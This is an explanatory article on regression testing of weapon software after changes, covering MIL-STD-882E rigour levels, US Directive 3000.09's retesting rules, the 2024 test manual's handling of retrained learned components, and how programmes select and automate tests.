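# Automated regression testing of weapon software and its limits for learning-based autonomy

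## Regression tests, weapon software and learned components

Regression testing means rerunning tests on software after a change to check that what worked before still works. It is routine for large programs. Weapon programmes use it more narrowly, to check safety functions. Missiles, gun mounts and combat aircraft run software that determines when a warhead may arm and when a trigger is live. Engineers revise that software repeatedly over a weapon's service life, and after each revision someone has to show that the safety functions still work.

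Regression testing developed around code that people write by hand. Some newer weapons also contain learned components, whose behaviour comes from training on data, such as a neural network that picks out vehicles in a video image. Rerunning old tests on such a weapon is still fairly easy, but the results are harder to interpret.

### The basic terms

A regression test is one that engineers rerun after a change to check that earlier behaviour has been preserved. *Software System Safety Implementation Process and Tasks Supporting MIL-STD-882E* (2018), a guide for US weapon programmes from the Joint Services Software Safety Authorities, gives a similar definition. A system's regression suite is its stored set of these tests and their expected results. Testers compare the changed version against a baseline, which is a reviewed and approved version that can be altered only through a formal change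 procedure.

Every test also needs a test oracle, which is a way to tell whether a result is right or wrong. The oracle can be a figure in a requirements document, a formula or an expert looking at a screen. In regression testing, it is often the earlier version's output. Under the guidance in NASA's *SWE-191*, a handbook page on regression testing, software assurance staff compare new results with previous ones and report every discrepancy. This is convenient, but if the earlier version was wrong, the comparison will miss the same mistake in the new one.

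A correct repair in one part of a program can cause problems in another because the parts share data, memory and processor time. If one routine changes, another that reads its output may receive a different value, or the same value a few milliseconds late. NASA warns that "fixed" code may well introduce new errors. A patch can push a computer already near capacity over its limit, or expose a race condition, a fault in which the outcome depends on which of two processes finishes first. NASA therefore wants projects to repeat the safety tests even after a minor change, for safety-critical code and for any software on the same platform.

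### An interlock, a patch and a rerun

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a software interlock stops an aircraft from releasing bombs unless the master arm switch is on, the wheels carry no weight and the pilot is pressing the release button. One test in the regression suite checks that the aircraft cannot drop bombs while parked.

The script loads version 4.1, the approved baseline, onto a test computer and simulates an aircraft on the ground. It sets master arm on, the wheel sensor reporting weight, and the release button held down as if jammed, all from power-on. The release command should stay at 0 for ten seconds. A comparison routine samples the log every 10 milliseconds and would fail the test if it found a single 1, but version 4.1 passes.

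Then ground crews complain that the wheel sensor flickers during taxiing, which fills the maintenance log with false faults. A programmer changes the sensor routine so that it holds its last reading until a new one has lasted half a second, and the false faults disappear. But the interlock uses the same routine, and the programmer has let the held value start at "no weight". For the first half second after power-on, the interlock therefore treats a parked aircraft as if it were flying.

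The overnight rerun on version 4.2 exposes this fault. The release command goes to 1 almost immediately and stays there until the half second is up, so the comparison fails. The patch goes back to its author, who fixes it with one line that sets the held value to "weight on wheels" at the start. The rerun catches the fault even though nobody suspected the interlock, which is the main reason to run the suite automatically after every change.

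However, the test caught the fault only because of the script's timing. If the script had let the system settle for one second before pressing the button, both versions would have passed, and 4.2 would have gone to the squadron with the fault in it.

### Severity, control and the rigour of testing

In US programmes the amount of testing that such a function receives follows from the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), the standard that engineers know as MIL-STD-882E. It contains four classes of accident severity. An accident is catastrophic if it could cause death, permanent total disability, irreversible and significant environmental damage or a loss of $10 million or more. It is critical if it could cause permanent partial disability, put at least three people in hospital, do significant but reversible environmental damage or cost between $1 million and $10 million. "Marginal"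 and "negligible" cover the rest. A safety-critical function is one whose failure, or incorrect operation, would lead directly to an accident in the top two classes. (These figures come from the 2012 text; the current edition is the Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), which incorporates a first set of changes.)

For most hazards, safety engineers multiply out risk in the familiar way, pairing severity with probability. The Department of Defense holds that this will not do for software, because the failure probability of a single software function is "difficult at best" to determine and past data cannot supply it. In place of probability, engineers judge how much control the software has over the hazard. Smith (2012), in *MIL-STD-882E*, a conference briefing on the scheme, sets out the order of work: start from an identified hazard, place the software in one of five control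 categories, combine category and severity into a criticality index, then check whether the programme has done the work that the index demands. The matrix, with the categories abridged, looks like this:

| Software's control over the hazard | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Full control, with no assured chance for anyone or anything else to step in | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
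| 2. Control, but independent safeguards have time to act | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3. Commands that someone or something else must complete, with redundant safeguards | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4. Information that influences an operator's decisions | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5. No safety role | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

A bomb that falls off a parked aircraft can kill, so the interlock belongs in the first column. If only software prevents a jammed button from releasing the bomb, the index is 1. Adding one independent safeguard that has time to act moves the function down a row, but the index stays at 1. At index 1, the programme must analyse requirements, architecture, design and code, and must run in-depth safety-specific tests. Index 2 does not require code analysis, and index 3 does not require design analysis either. Index 4 requires only safety-specific testing, and index 5 requires none of this work. The required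 depth of work is called the level of rigour. A programme manager who leaves index 1 work undone has to record the software's contribution to risk as high, then either pay for the work or prepare a formal case for accepting that risk.

The Joint Services Software Safety Authorities assign concrete test tasks to these levels, many of them about coverage, the share of the program's structure that the tests exercise. The top three levels require statement coverage, the top two also require condition/decision coverage, and the highest also requires modified condition/decision coverage. The interlock's rule, for example, is one line: release if the arm switch is on and the wheels are clear and the button is down. Statement coverage requires a test that executes that line, so one run with all three conditions true is enough. Condition/decision coverage requires each condition, and the decision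 as a whole, to come out both true and false at least once. Two runs are enough (all true, all false), provided the program evaluates all three conditions each time. Modified condition/decision coverage requires tests showing that each condition can change the outcome by itself, which takes four runs: all true, then each condition false in turn.

If a programmer accidentally deletes the wheel check, the one-run and two-run sets still pass. The four-run set fails because the run in which only the wheel condition is false now produces a release.

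At the top three levels, the same guide calls for programmes to rerun every test of any safety function they have updated, and to do the same for non-safety software that is not partitioned from the safety functions. This extension would bring the wheel-sensor patch into scope, since a team might easily have classed the sensor routine as maintenance. However, the customer and developer may agree to tailor the guide's tasks if they give written reasons.

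### Who tests, and on what

Developmental testing takes place during development, to find faults and check that the design meets its specification. In operational testing, independent military testers put the weapon in the hands of typical users under realistic conditions. Traditionally, operational testing followed developmental testing. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) aims for the two to overlap, so that testing keeps pace with software that developers deliver in small increments. Regression suites belong mostly to developmental testing, because a scripted comparison needs conditions that testers can repeat exactly, and a field exercise with soldiers offers few such conditions.

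The two kinds of testing still depend on each other. In *The Safe Advantage*, Marotta, Houston and Steffen (2024), of the US Army's Aberdeen Test Center, point out that a software safety risk discovered late in developmental testing can limit soldiers' part in the operational test and lead to restrictions on how units may use the update. They want developers to tag the safety tests in the suite, automate those they can, and run the rest on the complete system.

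Tests also differ in the equipment they use. In a software-only test, the program runs on an ordinary computer and everything around it is simulated, so engineers can run thousands of cases overnight. In hardware-in-the-loop testing, engineers run the weapon's real computer and software against simulated sensors and surroundings. This is slower and needs scarce equipment, but it can reveal faults that depend on the real processor, such as the overloads and race conditions that concern NASA. These faults may never appear on a desktop machine ten times as fast as the missile's computer. Both methods depend on simulation, and the Joint Services Software Safety Authorities expect programmes at the top two levels of rigour to validate their models against actual hardware and data.

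### Autonomy without learning, and learning without autonomy

Testing has to distinguish autonomy from artificial intelligence (AI), though people often use the terms interchangeably. The Department of Defense treats autonomy as delegation, in which a machine carries out an assigned task without outside control. AI is one way to achieve this. One kind of AI is machine learning, in which a system learns its behaviour from data without explicit programming. Another kind consists entirely of rules that people wrote.

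A weapon can therefore have no learned components and still be autonomous under the US directive on autonomous weapons, which defines the class as weapons that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. For example, a ship's gun might fire on any radar track that is within five kilometres, closing faster than 200 metres per second and not answering an identification signal. Its software moves between a few operating states (searching, tracking, engaging), and a table called a state transition matrix lists which states can follow which. An error may have terrible consequences, but an engineer can read the rules and test the software in the same way as the interlock.

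Conversely, a weapon can have a learned component but little autonomy. For example, a crewed aircraft may carry a neural network that marks possible targets on the pilot's display while the pilot makes every decision to fire. MIL-STD-882E adds to the confusion by using "Autonomous" as the name of the first control category in the matrix above, where it describes only how much the software controls. Engineers assign these categories the same way whether a person programmed the behaviour or training produced it.

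Some of the test tasks do depend on statement coverage. A single picture is often enough to execute nearly every statement in an image classifier, since the same multiplications run for every picture. The classifier distinguishes a truck from a bus using its weights, the millions of numbers set by training, which statement coverage does not measure. The Department of Defense lists this among the main difficulties of testing autonomous systems, because components that work as black boxes leave performance unknown in scenarios that nobody has tested.

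How serious that is for a regression suite depends on when the learned component changes. Three arrangements are possible.

In the simplest case, the weapon carries a frozen model, which changes only when the developers install a new version. When engineers patch the code around it, they can compare the old and new weight files bit by bit to confirm that the model is the same. Its behaviour may still shift, because a patch to the camera software can alter the images it receives. But engineers can trace that shift to the patched code, and the regression suite tests a model that stays fixed until the next version.

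Developers may also retrain the model from time to time, say after collecting pictures of a new vehicle, and install the result. The model stays frozen between installations. A conventional patch comes with a list of altered lines, so an engineer can trace which functions use them, but retraining may change every weight at once. Retraining can also introduce new errors while improving overall accuracy. Say the old model classified 950 of 1,000 test images correctly and the new one manages 960. The new model might have corrected 40 of the old errors and introduced 30 new ones. Each of those 30 is a negative flip, an input that the old model got right and the new model gets wrong. All 30 could be pictures of ambulances, and a tester who looks only at the total would still see an improvement.

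Finally, a weapon could keep learning during use, adjusting its own weights from sensor data. There would then be no installation step at which to run the test suite, and no fixed, approved version to serve as a baseline. A pass would apply only to the model as it was when tested. According to the Department of Defense's summary, states that endorsed the 2023 political declaration on military AI have agreed that leaders should use processes such as monitoring to ensure that self-learning systems keep their critical safety features.

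In all these cases, a passed suite strictly establishes only that the changed system's outputs satisfied the oracle on the inputs and equipment tested. Anything further is inference. For the interlock, that inference is well supported. Three yes-or-no conditions give eight combinations, so a tester can run them all, and someone can read the code to check whether the output depends on anything else, such as the time since power-on. Inferences about an image classifier lack this support. Even a small greyscale picture, 100 pixels by 100 with 256 shades, can take 256 to the power of 10,000 different values, a number more than 24,000 digits long, and no hand-written rule connects the images in the suite to the ones the weapon will encounter.

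## What official rules require after a change

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 is probably the most detailed public rule on retesting an autonomous weapon after a change. The department first issued it as *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) and replaced it with a 2023 version of the same title. In *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023), Paul Scharre, who led the working group that drafted the original, describes the replacement as the first major update.

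Both versions cover autonomous weapons and semi-autonomous ones, which engage only targets that an operator has selected. They apply to crewed and uncrewed platforms, so a fighter that cues targets to its pilot comes under the same testing rules as an armed drone. They exclude mines, cyber tools and unguided munitions. The directive is policy, not statute. It binds the Pentagon's own organisations and applies to contractors mainly through their contracts.

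### How the wording changed

The duty to retest starts after initial operational testing, the first full trial by independent testers. The 2012 text required new testing after every later change to confirm that "critical safety features" had not degraded. Programmes had to regression-test the software and use automated regression tools "whenever feasible". The glossary definition covered almost any software change, from an enhancement to a new configuration setting. Automated regression testing meant testing with tools and repeatable scripts, much like the overnight rerun that caught the interlock fault.

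In 2023 the word "regression" disappeared from both the rule and the glossary. The main differences are these:

| After a change | 2012 text | 2023 text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Method | A regression test of the software | "Best-available DoD means and methods" |
| Automation | Automated regression tools whenever feasible | Automated tools, such as modelling and simulation, whenever feasible |
| What testing must identify | New operating states and changes in the state transition matrix | New operating states and "other relevant changes" |
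| A new or revised operating state | Integrated developmental and operational testing | "Appropriate and tailored" testing, as the operational test director directs |
| A changed state transition matrix | Perhaps a new operational test of the whole system, if the director so directs | The same |

The newer rule appears weaker because compliance is harder to check. An inspector can ask to see a regression test's scripts and log, but a programme told to use "best-available" methods can argue that whatever it used was the best it had.

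There is a case for the new wording, though, because old tests reveal little about situations outside the suite, and a simulator can vary those situations by the thousand. The wording also lets the standard rise as methods improve. A programme could hardly avoid regression testing altogether, because showing that a safety feature has not "degraded" requires knowing how well it worked before the patch. So the 2023 text probably still requires some comparison with a baseline, but it no longer guarantees that the comparison will be scripted and repeatable.

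The newer text also gives more discretion to the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), who heads the Pentagon's independent test office. In 2012 the director's discretion covered only a new operational test of the whole weapon. Since 2023 it has also covered the extra tests for each new or revised operating state. The retesting paragraph now also begins with the phrase "as directed by the DOT&E", but the grammar leaves unclear whether the phrase applies only to collecting data from weapons in service or also to testing changes.

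Some of the 2023 additions are stricter. The weapon's owners must monitor whether changes in its design or surroundings require more testing. The software must also meet MIL-STD-882E, the safety standard that defines the levels of rigour. The 2012 text did not name that standard.

Another addition, which applies only to weapons with AI, requires testers to confirm that developers can rapidly reprogram the autonomy algorithms on new input data. Before a weapon that needs senior approval enters service, officials must also verify that reprogramming is fast enough to correct unintended behaviour promptly. This makes sense as a safety measure, because a weapon that misidentifies ambulances needs a quick fix. But each fix is itself a change that must be retested. If a team can retrain a classifier in a day and the retest takes three weeks, most of the delay in fielding the fix comes from the retest.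 The directive sets no time limit for reprogramming or retesting.

### A four-state example

Both versions define an operating state as a variable or vector that reflects the status of the system. A simple hypothetical weapon with four states illustrates the rule on states and transitions.

In the safe state it cannot fire. In search it scans for objects. In track it follows one object and checks its identity, and in engage it fires. The baseline version has this matrix:

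| From | To safe | To search | To track | To engage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safe | – | Yes | No | No |
| Search | Yes | – | Yes | No |
| Track | Yes | Yes | – | Yes |
| Engage | Yes | Yes | No | – |

The weapon can make eight of the twelve possible moves between states. It can enter the "engage" state only from the "track" state, so it never fires at an object whose identity it has not checked.

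Suppose crews complain that when a vehicle passes behind trees, the weapon loses the track, drops back to search and has to start again when the vehicle comes out. A programmer writes a patch that sends the weapon straight from search to engage if an object appears within two seconds and 20 metres of a lost track. This changes one "No" in the search row to "Yes". The patch works well in the trial that the crews asked for. But if an enemy vehicle stops behind the trees and a friendly truck drives out, the weapon fires at the truck without checking its identity.

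Most of the old regression suite would still pass, since the ordinary route from search through track to engage still works. A test that puts an object in front of a searching weapon and expects it not to fire would also pass, unless the script happened to include a recently lost track. For hand-written rules, a more reliable method is to extract the two matrices from the code and compare them, which immediately shows the changed cell.

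Regression testing had to identify that cell under the 2012 text, and the cell would surely count as a relevant change under the 2023 text. But in both versions a changed matrix only "may" lead to a new operational test of the whole system, so the director could decide that a few simulator runs are enough.

The outcome also depends on how the programmer builds the feature. If the patch had added a fifth state called "reacquire", with the same behaviour, the 2012 text would have required integrated testing of that state. With only a new transition, the programme could argue that no state was new or revised. A tester might reply that engage is a revised state because the weapon now enters it in a new way, and neither text settles this. Under the 2023 text, the director decides about the extra testing in either case.

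The directive does not prescribe how finely to describe the states, so a programme with a coarse matrix will find fewer changes to report. The definition allows a vector, so a team could record the mode together with the result of the identity check (friend, enemy or unknown) and the radio link (up or down). That gives 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 states and 24 × 23 = 552 possible moves. Suppose a patch lets the weapon fire at unknown objects after five seconds of tracking. The large matrix changes, because a move from "track, unknown" to "engage, unknown" has become possible. A matrix that records only the mode stays the same, because track to engage was already a "Yes".

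Even the large matrix would miss some changes to a learned component. If developers retrain the network that checks identity, the weapon may start to classify different vehicles as enemies while all 552 entries stay the same. Nobody can write out a comparable table for the network itself.

### When a change goes back to senior officials

Some changes require senior approval as well as testing. Under the 2023 text, an autonomous weapon outside certain exempt classes needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before it enters service. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition for the second.

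An approved weapon needs both reviews again if a modification substantially changes its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures, because the earlier approval no longer covers it. The 2012 text had no such clause about changed algorithms. The 2023 text also explicitly calls for legal review of modifications.

The rules give no measure for "substantially." If the officials approved a weapon for use against tanks, a version that also attacks trucks has a different target set and should go back to them. The search-to-engage patch is a less clear case, but a reviewer who had relied on the identity check would have good reason to call the patch a substantial change.

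It is even harder to say whether retraining changes the algorithm. The directive doesn't define the term, so a programme could argue that it does, because the weights change throughout the network, or that it doesn't. The Department's 2024 test manual supports the second answer. It defines an algorithm as a mathematical process that creates a model when run on data, so retraining with the same method and new pictures produces a new model from an unchanged algorithm. A working group can advise on whether a weapon needs review, but only if a military service or agency asks.

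Several classes of weapon are exempt from senior review however much their algorithms change. They include semi-autonomous weapons, and operator-supervised weapons that defend ships, bases or vehicles against incoming materiel such as missiles. A ship's defensive gun would normally be exempt. The retesting rules still apply to all these weapons.

The Pentagon has disclosed little about how it applies the reviews. In 2019 a spokesperson told the trade outlet Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to go through one. The outlet suggested that either no programme had met the conditions or those that did had received waivers. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) still described the Department as largely unforthcoming. No public case therefore shows how large a change to an algorithm has to be to require a review.

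The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review when there is an urgent military need. Human Rights Watch (2023) welcomed some of the added design and review requirements but criticised the Department for keeping that power in the new text. The waiver covers the approvals and the checks that go with them, but not the separate section on testing after a change, so an urgent need does not by itself release a programme from retesting.

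### The 2024 manual on learned components

The directive contains little about test methods. For learned components, testers have to turn to the Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (Manual 5000.101), which took effect on 9 December 2024. The manual concentrates on supervised learning, in which developers train a model on examples that come with the right answers. It excludes reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, and generative AI until test procedures for them mature. Test plans must still allow for hallucinations, even though these are mainly a problem of generative models. If reinforcement learning produced a drone's manoeuvres, Directive 3000.09 would still require retests after a change, but this manual would give testers no procedures for them.

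The manual divides data into four sets. Developers use the training set to teach the model and the validation set to adjust settings such as how fast it learns. Developers and testers then measure the finished model on a shared test set so that their results are consistent. The fourth, the independent test set, shares no items with the others, and the developers never see it. It should represent real operations and include both erroneous inputs and examples unlike anything in the training data.

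If developers can see the test pictures, they can train on them, perhaps by accident, and the model may then pass because it has memorised the answers. But keeping the pictures secret also prevents developers from using them in their nightly reruns. A programme will therefore need at least two suites, one that developers run after every change and another that independent testers run less often.

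The Department also envisages an independent test set that grows over time to cover more of the conditions of real operations. That is sensible, but a growing set makes versions harder to compare. Suppose an old model classified 940 of 1,000 pictures correctly, or 94 percent. Testers add 200 harder pictures, and the new model gets 1,110 of 1,200 right, or 92.5 percent, so it looks worse. But it may have got 945 of the original pictures and 165 of the added ones right, while the old model would have got only 140 of the added ones. Testers can find this out only if they keep the old model and run it on the enlarged set. They also need to keep results for each picture, because negative flips don't show up in the totals.

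Training is also partly random. The manual tells testers to allow for the possibility that several training runs on the same data will produce different models. Approving a dataset and a training method therefore does not mean approving every model they produce. The baseline has to be one particular set of weights, and a retrained model is a changed system even if the data stayed the same.

The manual brings back regression testing, which the 2023 directive omits. Test plans must set out when, how and how often developers train the models, including any training during test events. They must also identify the testing, regression and validation that each round of training requires, track versions of the data and models, and relate changes in performance to earlier tests. Test organisations must automate regression testing as far as possible. Evaluations must also cover the effects of compressing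 a model or converting it for another platform, since either can alter the results without any retraining.

After a weapon enters service, test organisations must support ways to detect drift, a shift in incoming data away from the data the model was trained on. They must also support monitoring of the weapon, for example through automatic alerts or the ability to return to an earlier version. An earlier version has known test results but may lack the correction that prompted the update.

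These procedures are fairly full, but they leave the most important decisions to each programme. The programme manager writes the criteria that trigger a new operational test after fielding. The manual also sets no pass mark, so a retrained model that newly misclassifies ambulances breaks no stated limit unless the programme has set its own.

### Binding rules and advice

The manual makes some steps mandatory and others optional. Testers "must" withhold the independent test data, and plans "must" cover retraining. The growth of the independent set and the passage about random variation between training runs are in a list of things that testing of the model "may" include. For programmes under the test office's oversight, the director can also approve exceptions and departures from the procedures.

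Guidebooks are weaker still, because they offer methods without requiring anyone to use them. One example is the Department's 2025 guidebook on autonomous systems, which warns about black-box components. A companion guidebook on AI-enabled systems came out on 27 February 2025, according to Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log*. Programme managers may depart from either guidebook if they meet the binding requirements.

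In October 2026, NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) described a report by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog. Officials had acknowledged that the Pentagon's AI projects, including weapons, do not always adhere closely to its own AI guidelines. Those guidelines cover responsible AI in general, so this is only indirect evidence about retesting, but it suggests that a binding requirement is worth more than a recommendation.

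The British Ministry of Defence's JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), applies to defence AI in general, not just to weapons. It covers a system's life from planning through to use and makes named senior officers responsible for AI in their organisations. Its first part is a directive, so it is binding within the ministry, much as Directive 3000.09 is within the Pentagon.

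International guidance is less detailed. In 2019, the states in the UN talks on autonomous weapons endorsed eleven non-binding guiding principles. Under one of them, risk assessment and mitigation should be part of the design, development, testing and deployment of weapons with emerging technologies. None specifically mentions retesting after an update.

### The position in December 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11*, which ordered the "Secretary of War" to update US Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. (The Pentagon has used Department of War as a secondary name since September 2025, as the Congressional Research Service (2026) explains.) It is unclear whether the Department met the deadline, and the 2023 text remains the latest version whose wording on retesting is known.

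Annual review would be a large change. Human Rights Watch noted in 2023 that the directive could remain valid for up to ten years, and CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* points out that the policy has never before had a fixed revision cycle. Rules that change every year could keep up with new kinds of model, but they could also change during a test campaign that takes longer than a year.

The memorandum's stated aims include the deliberate adoption of AI that respects the chain of command. Its passage on the directive does not mention retesting, so the new text could restore the regression testing requirement, keep the 2023 wording or drop the duty to retest. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the Department in June to ask how it would balance rapid adoption against the risk of enemy manipulation meant to cause friendly fire or civilian deaths. A revision could also change which weapons the directive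 covers. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues for updating the existing definitions instead of replacing them, and CSIS wants them to cover the whole chain of software that leads to a strike. Under the CSIS approach, an update to a targeting program far from any launcher might count as a change to a weapon.

The test manual's status is a little clearer. The university's log lists the instruction above it, 5000.98, with its original date of December 2024 and no later revision. But the log's latest entry is from April 2026 and the log omits the test manuals, so Manual 5000.101 could have changed without appearing there.

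The Pentagon is trying to speed up both software development and weapon approvals. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) reports that the new procedures took effect on 8 September 2026. In November Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a corrected memo on counter-drone weapons. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) describes the memo as an attempt to reform lengthy approval processes. If programmes write code faster and approve weapons sooner, they will probably have more changes to retest. The 2023 directive does not reduce this work, because its testing section applies whichever purchasing route a programme takes.

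In May 2025 Hegseth cut the office that oversees much of this retesting to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader, about half its previous staff, and ended its contractor support. His order did not repeal the office's legal duties. But the director needs people who can interpret test data to make the decisions assigned by the 2023 text, which are how much extra testing a new operating state needs and whether a changed matrix requires a new trial of the whole weapon.

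## How weapon programmes automate regression testing

Under the rules, each weapon programme decides much of how it retests a change. Programmes that automate the work use a pipeline, a chain of tools that builds each new version of the software, tests it and either moves it to the next stage or sends it back to its author. The Department of Defense's *Software Developmental Test and Evaluation in DevSecOps Guidebook* (2025), which is advisory like the department's other guidebooks, describes how such a pipeline should work. In DevSecOps, short for development, security and operations, teams write, secure, test and run software in one continuous cycle.

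### From requirement to script

The work starts with a traceability matrix, a table that links each requirement to the modules that implement it and the tests that check it. For the bomb interlock described earlier, one row might link requirement 114 (no release command while the wheels carry weight) to the interlock module, the wheel-sensor module and six tests. If a row lists no tests, nobody is checking that requirement. If engineers cannot devise a test for a requirement, the Department of Defense concludes that either the requirement needs rewriting or the design needs review.

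Tests should cover limits and invalid inputs as well as normal use. If a module has to store up to 50 tracks, for example, one test supplies 50 and another supplies 51.

*Automated Software Testing Implementation Guide* (Simpson and Wisnowski, 2017) recommends starting from a manual test. The person who will write the script works through the test with experienced testers, notes each step and turns the steps into code. It also helps to feed in deliberate errors and check that the script catches them. Otherwise, a script that reads the wrong column of the log could pass every version for years.

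Each script also needs an expected result. Simpson and Wisnowski describe producing these results as generally the most expensive part of testing, because people usually have to work out the right answers. Copying the output of the approved baseline is much cheaper, but it also copies the baseline's mistakes.

Metamorphic testing avoids some of this work by using a known property of the system to derive one answer from another. In Simpson and Wisnowski's example, sin x must equal sin(π − x), so one checked answer supplies the expected result for a second test. A gun's aiming software could be tested in a similar way. If the target moves from due north to due east at the same short range in still air, the computed bearing should turn by 90 degrees and the elevation should stay the same. This test could expose a fault already in the baseline, but not one that is the same in every direction,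 such as an elevation that is always 2 percent too high.

### Running the tests and sorting the failures

Code.mil's *Regression Testing with GenAI*, guidance on a Pentagon website for software developers, describes a typical schedule. A subset of the tests runs each time a programmer submits a change, and a broader set runs when the change joins the main version of the code. The full suite runs every night, and another comprehensive run takes place before release. A programme with 6,000 tests might run 300 of them in ten minutes at each change, so the programmer learns of an obvious mistake almost at once.

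Some tests need classified data or the weapon's own hardware, so they have to run outside this environment. They are also slower. According to Simpson and Wisnowski, scripts that operate the software through its screens run at close to real time, while some that call the code directly take less than a tenth as long. Tests on a missile computer connected to a simulator can't be sped up this way, because they are meant to run its software at the true speed. A thousand simulated flights of 60 seconds each take almost 17 hours, plus the time to reset the equipment.

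A test can fail even when the change broke nothing. The programme may have altered an output format on purpose, which makes the old expected result obsolete, or the test equipment may be faulty. Simpson and Wisnowski mention an automated test that stopped because the tool did not recognise the correct user name, "Gregg". Another script worked in the laboratory but failed elsewhere on an older laptop with a lower screen resolution. The Department of Defense therefore wants failure notices to go to the people who built the test environment and the developers of every module involved.

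Intermittent failures are harder to sort. Tests that operate software through its screens can give different results on identical software, but race conditions also cause failures that come and go, and a race condition could be the most serious fault in a weapon. Testers may be tempted to rerun a failed test until it passes, which could hide such a fault.

For each test, the log should record the test and requirement numbers, the test steps, the system's state, the expected and actual results, and whether the test passed. Developers then report on coverage, failures and repairs. Government testers check the logs to confirm that the tests ran, and the software cannot move to the next stage until the regression tests pass. NASA also has its software assurance staff record any risk that comes from the choice of tests, which is useful because most runs leave some tests out.

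### Choosing what to rerun

The simplest policy is to rerun every test. NASA recommends this if time permits, but considers it too expensive for even moderately complex systems and calls picking the right subset "an art and not a science".

One common approach is to choose which tests to rerun based on risk. The Department of Defense's minimum is to rerun the tests for the changed code and for modules that interact with it while the software runs. A change that affects the whole system, such as new encryption for every networked module, needs more tests. Beyond the minimum, testers should choose tests according to the risk to the mission. NASA suggests adding tests for complex code, boundary conditions and areas where errors have been frequent.

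The adjacency rule is easy to apply, but it can miss effects more than one step from the change. Suppose the wheel-sensor routine changes, and it passes its reading to a filter, which passes it to the interlock. The minimum rerun would cover the filter but not the interlock. NASA's stricter rule for safety-critical code is to repeat all the safety tests even after a minor change, so it would include the interlock.

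Testers can also analyse the code to find which tests a change could affect. One technique is program slicing, which finds all the statements that can influence a given variable. Another is to record which parts of the program each test executes and then select the tests that execute the changed parts.

The computer scientists Gregg Rothermel and Mary Jean Harrold gave this kind of selection a precise standard in the 1990s. Let P be the old program, P′ the changed program and T the regression suite. A test t in T reveals the modification if the two programs give different outputs, P(t) ≠ P′(t). A selection method is "safe", in a sense unrelated to accidents, if it keeps every test in T that reveals the modification. If all the old outputs were correct, a safe method also keeps every test in T that would expose a new fault.

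A method can meet this standard without knowing the new outputs in advance. It selects every test that ran code the programmer has since changed or deleted, or that would now reach added code. Any other test runs the same instructions on the same data as before, so its output should be the same.

Suppose the aircraft's suite has 2,000 tests. The altered wheel-sensor routine runs in 140 of them, and nine of those give a different output. A safe method based on executed code selects all 140, including the nine, and skips the other 1,860. A minimising method, which looks for the fewest tests that execute every changed statement, might select only two. If both tests let the system settle for a second before pressing the release button, they miss the power-on fault.

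Safe selection has two limits that matter for weapons. It only selects from tests that already exist, so if the suite has no power-on test, the method cannot supply one. It also assumes that nothing but the code has changed, including timing. Suppose the new sensor routine takes two milliseconds longer and makes another task miss its deadline. A test of that other task may now fail even though it never executes the sensor routine, and a safe method could have skipped it. NASA's rule also helps here, because it covers all software that shares a platform with safety-critical code. (For a retrained neural network, the method saves nothing, because the changed weights affect every test that uses the network.)

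### How much defence programmes automate

Most of this is advice about what programmes should do. Evidence about what they actually do is thinner and older.

Ahner, Wisnowski and Simpson (2017), in *Automated software testing in the DoD*, wrote that automated testing was scarce in practice, especially in government defence work, although the idea was decades old. Their one-year project, started by the Office of the Secretary of Defense and sponsored by the Navy, included about six months of research and interviews with staff who were using automation or considering it. Such interviews are a good way to learn how automation goes wrong, but they cannot show how many programmes do without it, and the article gives no adoption rate.

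Automating these tests is difficult partly because contractors do much of the early testing. Once the military receives the software, its testers mostly have to work through the same screens as the users. Ahner and colleagues warned against relying only on tools that record a person's actions and play them back, because these break easily. They advised programmes to treat automation as its own software project, with developers and a maintenance budget. They also said regression tests and other repetitive tests were the most likely to give a high return.

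In 2019 the Defense Innovation Board, a panel that advised the Pentagon on technology, published a more critical account. McQuade, Murray and colleagues (2019), in *Software Is Never Done*, argued that the department's ability to respond to threats now depended on how fast it could develop and field software. The Defense Innovation Board's *Metrics for Software Development* (2019) compares typical defence performance with targets. The targets below are for real-time software on custom hardware, such as aircraft controls or a ship's target tracking:

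| Measure | Target | Typical in defence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time for a full automated regression test | Under 1 week | 2 years |
| Time from finished code to code in use | Under 1 month | 1 to 18 months |
| Share of specifications and code that automated tests cover | 100% | Unknown |
| Share of bugs caught in testing, not in the field | Over 90% | Unknown |

The first row implies that a typical full test took about a hundred times as long as it should have, but I would not rely heavily on that ratio.

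The board called its targets notional and did not explain how it arrived at the two-year figure. No suite runs continuously for that long, so the figure probably includes manual work and waiting for approvals or equipment. The two unknowns may be more worrying, because those measures would show whether the suites were any good.

The Defense Innovation Board's main complaint in *Automated Testing and Evaluation* (2019) is that operational testing is often a "tailgate process" that begins only after development has finished. This delays useful software and leaves older, possibly vulnerable versions in service. The board also heard from a weapon programme that was setting up a pipeline for frequent releases. Its test plan took 18 months to be approved, and the approved process required it to do developmental and operational testing one after the other, which defeated much of the purpose of the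 pipeline.

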